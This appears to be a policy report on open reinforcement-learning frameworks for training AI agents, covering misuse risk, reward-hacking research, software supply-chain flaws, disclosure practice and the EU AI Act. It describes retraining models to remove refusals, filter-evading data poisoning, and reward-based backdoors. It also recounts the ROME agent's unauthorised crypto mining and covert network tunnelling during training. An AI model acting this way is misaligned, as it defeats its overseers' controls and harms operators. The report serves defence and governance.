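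The argument is weaker when many people rely on it. OpenAI used it in deciding to release gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk even if each one adds little. Likewise, the maintainers of each of the 11 frameworks described earlier could argue that theirs adds little because the other ten exist. Someone has to track the total risk as well as what each release adds.

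#### Evidence from cyberattacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers had paired agent software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers were finding old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, much faster, and were not exploiting new vulnerabilities.

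The attackers combined an existing model with an existing harness, which fits the view that attackers can do a lot without training anything. Anthropic likewise expects that the code around a model will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers. But the NCSC was reporting on attacks, not on how anyone had trained the models. A victim's logs may not reveal retraining, because a retrained model can send the same commands as an ordinary one.

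There is some evidence that attackers retrain models. Another NCSC report, covered in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, describes Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for their intelligence needs. But this retraining could be imitation learning, which needs no reinforcement-learning framework. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected most groups to use or repurpose existing models, and judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build narrow attack tools.

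#### Evidence from biology

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The result does not rule out a smaller effect, and the models have improved a great deal since. The trial also did not test whether a public framework could make a model more useful to novices.

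OpenAI's experiment comes closer, because it included training. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser and also rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that also had a browser. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The other open models had no such training, so the comparison probably overstates what releasing gpt-oss added.

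Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so it is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning contributes. OpenAI also used its own software rather than a public framework. To measure a framework's contribution, researchers would have to give novices two versions of the same model, one trained by imitation and the other trained further with a public framework, and compare how the novices perform on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty.

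### What outside researchers can study

The strongest case for open training code comes from research on how training goes wrong. Companies find many examples of reward hacking in their largest models, but outsiders cannot retrain those models to find the cause. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small text-based grid puzzles. Some puzzles have a visible reward and a separate safety score that the model never sees. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two, and neither larger models nor several standard remedies fixed this. The experiment depended on controlling the reward and tracking each model throughout training.

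Some remedies require changes to the trainer. One example is Wu and Tang's penalty for cheating, which is based on the model's internal "shortcut" signal. They also had to check that training did not change the signal's meaning, so they compared the original model with one trained where cheating was possible and another trained where it was not. The signal was almost identical in all three. This check involves training models, so it cannot be run with a finished model alone.

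*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a weak grader was wrong when it gave the model credit for rubric items it had not previously been credited for. Over the training run, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A developer who looked only at the rising reward would have thought training was going well.

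Having several public frameworks also helps researchers rule out bugs, because an effect that appears in two separate frameworks is unlikely to come from a mistake in one of them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026) made a grader worse in seven ways, such as using outdated rules, and trained models against each version. They repeated the work across nine configurations, with two frameworks and models from two companies. A central kind of damage appeared in all ten replication tests, and in seven of them it was clearly larger than chance variation.

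Some useful safety work needs only public environments and recordings. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 2.3% of the rewarded attempts sampled from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces were wrong fixes. The auditors also wrote tests that reject 290 of the 324 wrong fixes they confirmed in SWE-smith's data. Anyone training on those tasks can now use the tests.

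Some of this research could exist without public frameworks. GRPO is simple enough that a capable group could write a small trainer, and some outsiders work with companies, as Apollo Research did with OpenAI. Shared code mainly makes research faster and results easier to compare. Russinovich and colleagues could test one method on 15 models without first building and debugging their own training software.

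### The same code on both sides

One objection is that open training code saves attackers just as much time. Microsoft (2026) notes of its own experiment that developers normally use GRPO to make models better behaved, but that using it with a different reward makes them worse behaved.

Feng and colleagues used the same method for defence. Because GRPO learns nothing from attempts that all get the same reward, they trained models to be very certain of their safe answers to harmful requests. This leaves a later attacker little variety to reward. They also prove a limit on how much the model can learn in one update:

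$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

The left side is the size of the gradient, which determines how much training changes the weights. $\bar H$ is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and $C$ is a constant. If the uncertainty falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the limit halves. A second part of the defence adds small random changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so an attacker who does shift the model towards those tokens tends to get gibberish.

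The team had to carry out the attacks to test their defence, which cut the harmfulness score by an average of 52.4% across three models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Two earlier defences cut it by 2.7% and 10.1%. The new defence does not replace protection against supervised training, which can supply harmful answers directly, so the team suggests using both.

Withdrawing public frameworks would therefore hinder both misuse and safety research, but it would probably hinder the research more. Someone who wants a model without refusals can use abliteration or supervised training, or download a version that someone else has already altered. A researcher studying how reinforcement learning produces cheating has no such substitute. On present evidence, the case for keeping general training code open is stronger than the case for restricting it. That would change if someone used a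 public framework to give a model a seriously dangerous ability that no open-weight model already had and that imitation could not produce.

### Where a safeguard could act

#### The code

A maintainer could add a filter that stops a run when the tasks look harmful, but users have the source code and can delete the filter or install an earlier version. The framework also has limited information to act on, because the user supplies the grader. A filter strict enough to block all hacking tasks would also block defensive work such as that of Normann and colleagues.

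A check can still help users who aren't trying to get around it. Russinovich and colleagues cite studies in which even harmless-looking training data weakened a model's safety behaviour, so a developer can do this by accident. A framework could measure refusals before and after training and save both figures with the weights. HarmBench and StrongREJECT together contain 713 requests. At 500 tokens per answer, answering them all once would take about 360,000 tokens, less than half of what Molt generated in one training step in the throughput test mentioned earlier. Scoring the answers would take more compute. Maintainers could reasonably turn the check on by default for chat models and leave it optional for others.

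#### Particular environments

Withholding environments works only if they are hard to rebuild, and in cybersecurity many are easy to rebuild. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes software that turns public hacking-competition material into working containers within minutes. Training by imitation alone on 486 recorded attempts improved results by up to 9.9%. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes how to train security agents without any running environment.

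The case for withholding material is stronger in biology. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A public hub could refuse to list such material and leave its authors to share it with researchers they know. Fewer people could then check the results, and someone would have to decide who gets access.

Authors can also publish an environment without the model they trained in it. OpenAI withheld the weights of the models it had deliberately made dangerous and described their training only in general terms. Normann and colleagues released their code, data and trained model, arguing that the techniques were already public and that the release helps defenders. Their argument is reasonable for well-known Linux weaknesses, but following their example would be a mistake for rarer skills.

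#### The weights

A company has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights. It can test how dangerous the model becomes after hostile training, as OpenAI did, or build in a defence like Feng and colleagues'. It can also remove dangerous material from the original training data, though this had little visible effect when OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction.

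After release, the company cannot add a defence to copies that others hold. It can set conditions of use, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads or modifies its published weights. Such conditions give the company grounds for a complaint if it can identify the user, but they do not stop a training run.

#### Hosted training services

A hosted service runs the training on its own machines, so its operator can refuse a job or close an account. Thinking Machines Lab offers one such service, Tinker, which rLLM users can choose for their weight updates. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to follow an acceptable-use policy. The company may review their activity and data, automatically or by hand, and may suspend them immediately for a violation. Under the terms, monitoring is a right "but not the obligation", so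 a particular run may go unreviewed.

Customers can also download the weights of some open models after training them on Tinker, and the company can't see what they do with the model after that. Checking the training data beforehand would miss some attacks. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used specially formatted examples that contained no harmful requests to weaken refusals in 16 models, including closed Gemini and GPT models.

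Testing the trained model as well would be safer. Tinker, Prime Intellect's Lab and similar services could run the refusal test described above before a customer downloads the weights, and have a person review any large drop in refusals. This would catch the changes that Feng and colleagues measured, whatever the training data looked like. The test would not detect a new hacking skill, which requires separate tests. Some customers have good reasons to reduce refusals, for example in security work, so the service would need a way to approve them.

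These controls matter most for large models. A customer whom Tinker turns away can use a public framework to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model on rented processors for the price of a lunch. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 takes far more hardware and skill, so losing access to a hosted service would be a real obstacle.

Hosted services could also give outside researchers some of what open code gives them. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* predicts that Tinker will make reinforcement-learning experiments substantially easier and lead to more safety papers on big models. Tinker's design allows many kinds of research without direct access to the model. Wu and Tang's penalty would be harder to run this way because it needs the model's internal activity during training, which a service would have to expose deliberately.

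## Security of the frameworks and environment packages

Attackers can also target the people who train agents. Training depends on code, machine images and data from strangers, and it runs on machines that hold model weights and cloud passwords. An attacker who slips malicious code into one shared package can steal from every team that installs it. An attacker can also publish a task that contains no malicious code but teaches the model an unwanted behaviour.

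### What runs when a user installs an environment

When a researcher installs a framework and then a bug-repair environment from a public hub, the installer also fetches the packages they depend on, and the packages those depend on in turn. Code from any of these packages can run before training starts, because Python executes certain files in its package folder every time it launches, even if the user's program never uses the package they came from.

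An environment is also a program. In Prime Intellect's design, the package's author writes each task's set-up steps, tools and reward functions in Python. The reward functions normally run outside the agent's sandbox, with the permissions of whoever started the run, so even a sandbox that fully contains the agent doesn't protect against a malicious reward function.

| Part | Where it usually runs | What malicious code in it could reach |
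|---|---|---|
| Framework and its dependencies | Training machines | Weights, training data, cloud keys and the internal network |
| Environment's loader and reward functions | The process that manages the attempts | Everything that process's account can open, often including keys for paid models |
| Machine image | Sandbox | The task's files, and any address the network rules allow |
| Datasets and model files | Any machine that opens them | That machine's files and credentials, if the file format can carry code |
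| Ray, vLLM and SGLang | Every machine in the cluster, or those that generate attempts | Weights, and often other machines |

Python programmers often save objects in a format called pickle, and opening a pickle file can run code stored inside it. A dataset or a set of weights in this format is therefore as risky as a program. Many developers now save weights in the safetensors format, which avoids the problem by storing only numbers and their labels.

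### Published flaws in the shared software

verl itself has at least two published flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50461* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a script that could run code hidden in a malicious model file. The other flaw is in a grader. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026), a function that checks mathematical answers could execute text as code, though an attack would be difficult. Such graders read answers that the model wrote, so a flaw in one could let the agent run commands outside its sandbox.

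verl, OpenRLHF and several other frameworks use Ray to start programs on all the machines in a cluster. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious website attack a developer who was running Ray. The entry dates from November 2025, and a fixed version was already available. Nearly nine months later, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

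Ray also has a weakness in its design, which lets anyone who can reach its job-submission service run code on the cluster. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2026) records the developers' reply that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. OffSeq's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* describes attackers taking over exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency. ROLL also uses Ray, so a hijacked cluster is another possible explanation for the mining during ROME's training, though it would not explain why the suspicious traffic coincided with the agent's tool calls.

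Many operators do not have a strictly controlled network and leave internal services open to the internet. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes how researchers at Lava searched for exposed copies of an NVIDIA monitoring tool. They found it on more than 2,000 servers, which belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported over 12,000 processors. The tool's flaw lets a stranger crash the monitoring but does not expose weights. Framework maintainers could have their start-up scripts generate a password for each internal service and accept connections only from the cluster's private addresses. Users with unusual networks would have to change these settings by hand.

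Two more Ray flaws involve malicious datasets. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57516* (2026) describes dataset archives that could run code on every machine that processed them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41486* (2026) describes a flaw that let a file run code before Ray read any rows, so even inspecting a downloaded dataset was risky.

Users of vLLM had to upgrade repeatedly. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778* lists version 0.14.1 as the fix for a flaw in how vLLM handled images. But according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, for two model families that version ran code supplied with a model even when the user had told it not to. The developers had fixed this problem twice before without covering every place where it occurred.

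Some of the most serious flaws for reinforcement learning have been in SGLang. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published six of them. One let a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights if the operator hadn't set an access key. Another was in the function that loads new weights from disk. CERT/CC recommends turning off unused functions, but a training run can't turn off every function that loads weights, because the trainer has to send new weights to the generation program after every update. In another notice, CERT/CC describes a scheduling service that SGLang opens to outside connections by default.

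The table gives severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10, on which 9 or more is critical.

| Flaw | Severity | Who was exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl: malicious model file | 6.5 | Users of one file-merging script | – |
| verl: mathematics grader | – | Versions up to 0.7.1 | – |
| Ray: malicious website | Critical | Developers running Ray on their own computers | 2.52.0 |
| Ray: job submission | 9.8 | Clusters that outsiders can reach | Developers reject the report |
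| Ray: dataset archives | 8.6 | Users who load untrusted archives | 2.56.0 |
| Ray: dataset files | 8.9 | Versions from 2.54.0 | 2.55.0 |
| vLLM: image handling | 9.8 | Servers running a video model | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM: code supplied with models | 8.8 | Users of two model families | – |
| SGLang: malicious model, reranking function | 9.8 | Versions before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |
| SGLang: six flaws | – | Mainly servers that outsiders can reach | No patch on 30 July 2026 |

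A flaw with a high severity score can leave some training runs unaffected. According to GitLab, the vLLM image flaw affects only servers running a video model, so a team training a text-only coding agent could ignore it.

### Malicious releases of official packages

Attackers got credential-stealing code into official packages for AI developers at least four times in 2026. The case closest to agent training is PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. On 30 April, its maintainers told users of two compromised versions to replace all their credentials and rebuild their machines, in a notice reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). In mid-May the maintainers were still investigating how the attacker had got in.

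Some agent frameworks automatically install LiteLLM, a gateway for sending requests to many companies' models. LiteLLM was attacked twice. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions published in March were available for about 40 minutes. The developers believe the March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases.

The forty-minute LiteLLM compromise reached the AI companies' suppliers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported a breach at Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* adds that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its private training data.

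Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the October attacker used the accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. The attacker changed the release process with one account, approved the release with a second, and deleted the records with a third. The requirement for a second person's approval did not stop the attacker, who controlled both accounts.

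The October package was available for 104 minutes. A team that rebuilds its training image once a day, at a random time and with the newest packages, would have had about a 7% chance of installing it. A team that installs the newest packages whenever a sandbox starts would almost certainly have installed it. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines.

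The attacker apparently found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of LiteLLM's own gateway. The company had seen Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, include a user's GitHub token in text that passed through such a gateway. rLLM's gateway and Molt's capture server keep similar records, so a complete log of attempts can also contain credentials. Maintainers could have the software mask anything that looks like a token before archiving the log. The software would have to keep the unmasked text only until the trainer had finished with the attempt.

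In November, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the second version appeared after Python's package index had quarantined the first. Removing a bad release therefore does not lock the attacker out. The attackers in the four incidents did not alter any of the 11 frameworks compared earlier, but a framework's users can install a compromised package without choosing it.

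### Tasks that teach the wrong thing

A poisoned task can do damage without opening files or sending data, which are the actions a scanner can look for in a credential stealer. For example, a repair task might ask the agent to fix a failing download, with tests that pass only if the program stops checking the server's security certificate. The package installs cleanly, and the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it, so the task meets Prime Intellect's validation rules. If some attempts turn the check off and others don't, GRPO reinforces the ones that do, because only those pass the tests.

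Screening the text of training data is also unreliable. Standard filters often catch openly malicious examples, but *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes an attack designed to evade these filters. The attacker trains a teacher model on biased material, has it write harmless-looking text, filters that text and trains student models on what remains. The aim is to pass on the bias through examples that neither people nor automated filters would flag. A hub that allows unlimited upload attempts would also let attackers revise a package until it passes the hub's filter.

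Such attacks work most directly through shared trajectories, like Orchard's imitation data, which the model learns to reproduce. They work less well through reinforcement-learning environments. The model is not trained to repeat text that an attacker plants in a task's files, because the loss mask excludes that text from the loss. The attacker also cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries.

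An attacker who writes an environment writes both the instructions and the grader, and can therefore ask for a behaviour and then reward it. If everyone else's tasks punish that behaviour, the model might learn to show it only in situations that resemble the attacker's tasks. This would be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning, can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault behaves badly on unrelated requests. Poisoning through rewards is therefore possible, but results from fine-tuning are a poor guide to how much poisoned data it would take.

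Even rare poisoned tasks can turn up often during training. If 1% of the tasks in a collection are poisoned, a training step with 64 tasks has a 47% chance of including at least one. To measure the danger, researchers could create versions of a public collection with different numbers of harmless test poisons, such as tasks that reward an odd variable name, and train the same model on each version.

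Knowing which examples caused a bad behaviour would also help. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests one way to find out by checking whether insecure-code examples push a model's weights in a similar direction to the harmful outputs that appear later. Frameworks could make such investigations easier by recording which tasks, and which version of each, they used in every update. At 100 bytes per task, the record for 1,000 steps of 64 tasks would take about 6 megabytes.

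### How well each defence works

Pinning, or fixing the exact version of every package, would have protected many of the victims. Users of LiteLLM's official machine image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its dependencies. In October, users who requested the image tagged "latest", or even "main-stable", could get the malicious build. A pin should therefore include a fingerprint of the file's contents. But pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so someone has to review the pins when a fix like Ray's comes out.

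Waiting a few days before installing new releases is another protection that takes little effort. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that GMO Flatt Security's customers escaped the October attack because its service holds new packages for three days. The company benefits from this claim, but it is plausible, since the index withdrew both malicious LiteLLM releases in under two hours. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

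Signatures would not have stopped the October attack because, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A valid signature shows which system produced a file, so it helps against copies that someone altered later. LiteLLM has since switched to signing without a stored key, which leaves no key to steal, but an attacker could still misuse the release system.

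Records of origin are more useful if software checks them automatically. The build record for October's container image named a repository owned by "Berri-AI", but the real owner is "BerriAI". An installer that knew the correct name could have rejected the image. An automatic comparison could also have found three files that were in the Python package but missing from the public source code.

Scanning works well against known kinds of malicious code, and three security companies caught the Microsoft releases this way. But running a scanner alongside release passwords is a risk, as LiteLLM found in March. LiteLLM now runs its scans in isolated environments and keeps its release process in a separate repository. Scanning does little against poisoned tasks, because they may contain only ordinary code and tests.

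Least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, limits the damage when other defences fail. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that build machines should be deleted after each job, use credentials that expire within an hour, and make outgoing connections only to an approved list. Frameworks could apply the same principle by running each environment's loader and grader on a machine without weights or long-lived keys. Huang and colleagues already separate DeepSeek's training servers from its sandboxes, and NeMo Gym's separate servers would make this fairly easy. Most of the work would be in rewriting graders that share a process with the trainer.

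Before listing a package, a hub could install it in an empty sandbox and record which addresses it contacts. Ten minutes of sandbox time at the commercial price used earlier would cost about 4 cents per upload. A careful attacker could delay the malicious behaviour until after the test, so the hub should also have a person read the code of its most popular packages. That person could also spot a grader that rewards something odd, which an installation test would miss.

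A private channel for reporting flaws only helps if someone answers. GitLab notes that verl's developers did not respond to the report about the grader. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC about the reranking flaw, and CERT/CC's attempts to coordinate with them on the six later flaws also failed. SGLang's repository already has a section for security advisories, so the main constraint seems to be people's time. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them. This would give organisations with access time to upgrade, but leave everyone else exposed for longer.

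| Project | Defences and responses on record |
|---|---|
| verl | No response to the report about its grader |
| Ray | Fixed versions for three of the four flaws above; leaves access to job submission to the operator |
| vLLM | Public advisories and fixed versions, with one incomplete fix |
| SGLang | Advisory section and a fix for the reranking flaw; had begun replacing pickle by July 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Pinned official image, isolated scans, signed releases and published incident reports |
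| Environments Hub | Prime Intellect's overview mentions no review, signing or scanning |

For a small framework with few maintainers, the best first steps are probably to publish a list of every dependency with its pinned version and hash, and to name two people to answer security reports. Most package tools can generate the list automatically. Answering reports takes more work, and companies that train commercial models with the framework could reasonably pay for it.

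## What maintainers disclose and what the law asks of them

A team that wants to avoid another's mistakes depends on what the other team publishes. Developers follow no common reporting format, so each one decides what to report about its training runs, tasks and incidents. They are largely free to do so under European and American rules, which mostly target finished models and products and exempt much open-source code.

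### What four teams report today

Some gaps in the table arise only because the documents cover different subjects. The ROME paper and Xiaomi's MiMo report present models, DeepSeek's DSec paper describes a sandbox platform, and Prime Intellect's July release is a collection of tasks.

| Item | ROME | DSec | MiMo-V2.6 | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Tokens, batch size and learning rate for further pretraining | Platform hardware and software | Batch size, learning rate, clipping limits, staleness, task mix and cost, with a public run log | Configuration and charts for one run |
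| Tasks and exclusions | Sources and filtering steps | Types of task | Sources and checks; about 7,000 tasks released | Cards listing changes, checks and every excluded task |
| Reward-hacking rate | – | – | Confirmed cheats below 2% of attempts | Acknowledged, without a rate |
| Incidents | One passage, without dates or counts | Individual cases, without dates or rates | Timeline of technical failures; examples of cheating | – |
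| Safety tests of the model | No section on them | Not a model release | No section on them | Not a model release |

Xiaomi's report is the most complete on training. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, 68% of the training tasks were in coding, 13% in design, 12% in general tool use, 4% in cybersecurity and 3% in following long contexts. The report also has a timeline of every interruption, including memory errors in the processors and a grader that became unreachable after step 14. Xiaomi's developers evidently kept good records of when and why the run failed, so recording what the agents did would not require a new kind of system.

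DeepSeek's paper is better on agent behaviour. Huang and colleagues name the exact system command that an agent used to try to get around file restrictions, and the file that crashed a kernel when an agent read it. Other operators could test their own machines against both. But Huang and colleagues give no rates, so operators cannot tell which problem to fix first.

The ROME team apparently had more information than it published. *Let It Flow* describes combining the logs from the whole dataset and analysing them statistically. It lists the three resulting categories (safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness) but gives no figures for any of them.

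Prime Intellect is the most open about its tasks. Each of its cleaned software collections has a card that describes what changed from the original and how the company checked it. Excluded tasks stay available, so a researcher who thinks the company was too strict can put them back.

Safety testing is the weakest item. Xiaomi reports results on five cybersecurity benchmarks, but presents them as measures of ability. On ExploitBench, which tests how far an agent gets in attacking software, the larger MiMo model scored 47.9, up from 16.6 for its predecessor. The report has no section on whether the model refuses harmful requests, or on whether hostile retraining would make it more dangerous.

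### How the ROME incident became public

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* dates the ROME paper's upload to 31 December 2025. The paper describes the mining and the hidden network channel partway through a section on training data. Its abstract mentions checks on the safety of that data but not the incident. Axios covered the story on 7 March 2026, 66 days after the upload. Researchers can revise a preprint after posting it, so the first version may not have contained the passage. If it did, the account of a serious security incident was public for more than two months and received little attention.

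Some details changed as the story spread. Live Science wrote that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage", although the violations came from training runs. It also presented mining as a way for the agent to get a higher reward, which the paper does not show.

The incident then entered a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The summary in the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* is AI-generated and broadly matches the paper. But the explanation of why this counts as an incident is about a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails and outages at Amazon's cloud service, none of which involved ROME. The software probably worked from a news article that covered several stories. Researchers can use the entry to count incidents,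 but it adds nothing about the cause that the paper had not already disclosed.

### What a reporting channel would have changed

A reporting channel could have helped other users of ROLL and ROCK, which are public, though it would not have prevented the first violation at Alibaba. After a two-paragraph notice, those users could have checked their network rules within a day. Instead, they had to notice the passage in the paper or wait for the news.

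A report made at the time would also have preserved better evidence. A standard form would have prompted the team to consider other possible causes, such as a compromised package, while it still had the machines to examine.

But early reports are often wrong. If the ROME team had sent a notice on the morning of the alerts, they would have blamed bad network rules or an intruder. Software security teams handle this by publishing a short warning first and a full account later. The same approach would suit agent incidents, provided the first notice separates observations from suspicions.

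The harder problem is that a team that reports an incident can get bad publicity it would have avoided by keeping quiet. Alibaba's researchers volunteered an embarrassing story and got headlines about a rogue agent. A reporting channel would work better if it accepted confidential reports and published the technical lessons without naming the company, much as aviation safety schemes do. Outsiders could then check less of the evidence, but maintainers would probably hear about more incidents.

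### Four disclosures a project could adopt

#### A record of each run

A framework could write a machine-readable file at the end of every run. Besides the version and hardware details suggested earlier, the file would include the number of attempts per task, the staleness limit, the sandbox type, the network rules, and how many attempts the framework discarded and why. The framework already has nearly all of this. Storing twenty numbers for each of 1,000 steps would take about 160 kilobytes.

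The record should give the number of attempts audited for cheating as well as the number of cheats found. If a team audits 250 random attempts and finds no cheats, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate a random sample of 250 would contain no cheats about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a training step of MiMo's size, 1.2% is about 300 attempts.

It should also include how well the detector works. A team could mix known cheats into the audit and count how many the detector catches. If it catches 80% of them, a confirmed rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 2.5%, assuming no false positives.

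Companies will not want to publish everything in such a file, since a task mix can be a trade secret. Maintainers could therefore have the framework save the full record on the user's own machines and offer a shorter version for publication. Even a private record would help a team investigate an incident six months later.

#### A card for each environment

An environment card would expand on the short statement that hubs could require about an environment's origin, network needs and grading. For the bug-repair task, the card would also give the licence and a contact, and it might note that a few tests are sensitive to timing. Prime Intellect's cards already cover exclusions and checks, so the main additions would be network needs, known ways to cheat and a dual-use rating.

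Dual-use means useful for both harmless and harmful purposes. Xiaomi's release shows why a rating would help. In about 1,000 of its roughly 7,000 public tasks, the agent gets a program's source code and a working copy, and must write an input that triggers a known security flaw. *MiMo-V2.6* describes this as a basic offensive skill that underlies the development of working attacks. The tasks also help with defence, because a programmer has to reproduce a flaw before fixing it.

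An author's own opinion is a weaker basis for a danger rating than a measurement. Xiaomi's developers first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger MiMo model, which raised its score on an internal test matching the released security tasks from 5.7 to 31.3. Training on the released tasks then raised the score to 47.0. A card could report these figures so that readers can compare them with what existing models can do. For most environments, such as calendar scheduling, "no particular concern" would be enough.

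If each card took two hours to write, cards for all 23 collections in Prime Intellect's release would take about 46 hours, a little over one working week. Keeping the cards up to date would take longer, because people will keep finding new ways to cheat.

#### A template for incident reports

The ROME paper is a good test of what a template should ask, since it is one of the few detailed public accounts.

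| Question | Answer in the ROME paper |
|---|---|
| When did it happen? | "Early one morning", then at irregular intervals |
| How many runs and attempts were involved? | Several runs; no count of attempts |
| Which version of the model? | – |
| Which sandbox and network settings were in force? | – |
| How did the team find out? | Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised an alert |
| What links the agent to the event? | Matching times and logged tool calls; raw logs unpublished |
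| How did the team rule out other causes? | – |
| What changed afterwards? | New safety training data |

Someone with access to the logs could probably have filled in the three empty answers in an afternoon. The template should accept "unknown", or people will put off reporting until they finish investigating. It should also cover failed attempts. An agent that tries to reach cloud credentials and gets blocked has caused no damage, but other operators would want to know which route it tried.

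#### A stated security policy

A security policy can fit on one page. It names a private contact, promises a reply within a set time and lists the versions that still get fixes. Maintainers also have to answer the reports they receive, and those of verl and SGLang left some reports unanswered. For agent frameworks, the policy should also state whether the maintainers want reports of dangerous agent behaviour or only of flaws in the code, because few people would think to report an agent's port scan as a software bug.

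#### Who could insist

Maintainers can adopt all four disclosures voluntarily, but busy volunteers tend to skip paperwork that nobody checks.

| Disclosure | Work | Main benefit | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run record | Some programming once, then automatic | Others can repeat a result or trace a problem | Conferences, for papers based on a run |
| Environment card | A few hours for each collection | Users know the risks before they train | Hubs, at upload |
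| Incident report | An afternoon or more for each incident | Other operators can close the same gap | Foundations, for projects they host |
| Security policy | One page, then continuing staff time | Flaws reach someone who can fix them | Foundations; for some organisations, European law |

Hubs have the most leverage because they can refuse to list a package that has no card. They could start more gently by displaying "no card" beside the package, as with test results. Foundations could require a project to have a security policy before promoting it. This would be a new kind of requirement for the Agentic AI Foundation, whose criteria for its middle stage concern adoption and community.

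Conferences could ask for run records along with the reproducibility checklists that many already use. That would help with academic work, but companies often post technical reports without submitting them to a conference. Customers, or the hubs that host the weights, would have to press those companies for the records.

### The EU AI Act and open-source tools

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider depends on other people's components, so Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with each supplier about the information and technical access the provider needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, suppliers who make "tools, services, processes, or components" public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.

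Frameworks such as verl and TRL fit this description of a tool well. A company that trained a recruitment agent with verl would normally need no agreement with verl's maintainers. The European Commission's *Recital 89* explains why and adds that open-source developers should be encouraged to use documentation such as model cards and data sheets. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so maintainers could follow this advice by publishing an environment card but would not have to.

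*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and kept the exemption. It also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines, which the Act caps at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendment delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

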